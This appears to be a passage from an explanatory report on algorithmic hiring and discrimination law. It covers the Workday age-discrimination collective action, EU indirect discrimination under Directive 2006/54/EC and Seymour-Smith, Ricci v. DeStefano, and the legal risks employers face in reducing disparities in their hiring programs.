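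Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the collective and reject the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people. It says that two different companies built the features, that each customer configures them separately, and that the customers' recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained contain no ages. A hearing on both motions is due on March 9, 2027, and the court has not decided whether the software discriminated.

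These are problems of measurement as well as law. Without applicants' ages, nobody can calculate a selection rate for older ones. Each employer may also use different settings, so pooling hundreds of employers could hide or create a gap, as it can in the pymetrics data.

Workday notes that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because people join a lawsuit like this after employers reject them, so we would expect rejections from both kinds of employer. A useful analysis would compare the gap in outcomes between older and younger applicants at employers with the feature to the gap at employers without it.

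The federal opinion has little direct bearing on the collective action because the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left out the separate statute on age discrimination. Under that statute, an employer can still defend a practice by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age.

### Indirect discrimination in EU law

The closest equivalent in the European Union is indirect discrimination. Under Directive 2006/54/EC, which covers sex equality at work, it occurs when an apparently neutral rule would put people of one sex at a "particular disadvantage". The employer can justify the rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving a legitimate aim.

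The directive sets no numerical threshold. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered a British rule that allowed only employees with two years' service to claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, a gap of 8.5 points and a ratio of 0.89. The court said these figures did not appear to show a considerable difference, but added that a smaller gap could count if it persisted over a long period. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* argues that the law is difficult to turn into a fixed rule for software because it relies on judgement and context.

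The phrase "would put" also means that a claimant does not always need statistics, which helps someone who has no access to an employer's records. The employer shares the task of addressing alternatives, because a practice is hard to call necessary if a milder one would work as well. In the running example, a European employer would have to explain why its program still used career breaks when a version without them was almost as accurate.

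### Whether acting on a gap is itself discrimination

An American employer that leaves the 15-point gap alone risks a disparate impact claim from women. If it changes the program to shrink the gap, men who lose interviews may claim that it discriminated against them because of their sex. New Haven faced a similar choice when white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam. The city discarded the results, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court held that this was unlawful discrimination. Discarding them would have been lawful only if the city had a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

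The Office of Legal Counsel reads *Ricci* broadly, arguing that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. It also cites a case that applied *Ricci* to sex. On that view, dropping career breaks to help women would wrong the men who lost interviews, at least 24 of them in the comparison of the two programs. The concern is reasonable when an employer starts with the desired percentages and works backwards, as it would by exchanging 16 interviews to reach a ratio of 0.8.

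The opposing argument is that looking for an unnecessary barrier treats applicants more fairly as individuals. Removing career breaks from the program applies one rule to everybody and would also benefit men who took time out to care for a parent. *Ricci* does not rule this out, since the majority wrote that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. Timing therefore matters, because rerunning the program on this year's applicants would cancel interviews that men had been offered, while retraining it for next year's applicants takes nothing from anyone who has already earned a place.

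The Office's broad position is also hard to reconcile with the third step of the test, which the Office accepts. Under that step, an employer can be liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap. To avoid liability, the employer has to measure the gap and choose the alternative at least partly because its gap is smaller. If that motive made the choice discriminatory, the employer would break the law by doing what the same statute requires.

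Some ways of reducing a disparity carry much more legal risk than others. A lower cut-off score for women is the clearest violation, because the 1991 amendments prohibit employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex. Dropping an input that adds nothing to the program's accuracy is the easiest change to defend. The hardest case is when an employer knowingly accepts a less accurate program to reduce the disparity, because that is then its only reason for the change.

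Employers have also lost some protection for voluntary measures. Until July 2026, they could defend certain programmes by showing that they had relied in good faith on the EEOC's 1979 affirmative action guidelines. The agency has rescinded those guidelines, and Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to review any programme that gives an advantage based on a protected characteristic. Husch Blackwell notes that two Supreme Court decisions, from 1979 and 1987, that allow limited voluntary plans still stand.

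The National Law Review article recommends that employers keep analysing their data, but through lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege can keep the results confidential. This advice is understandable for employers that fear lawsuits from both sides, but those that follow it may know their group disparity precisely and still have a legal reason not to publish it.
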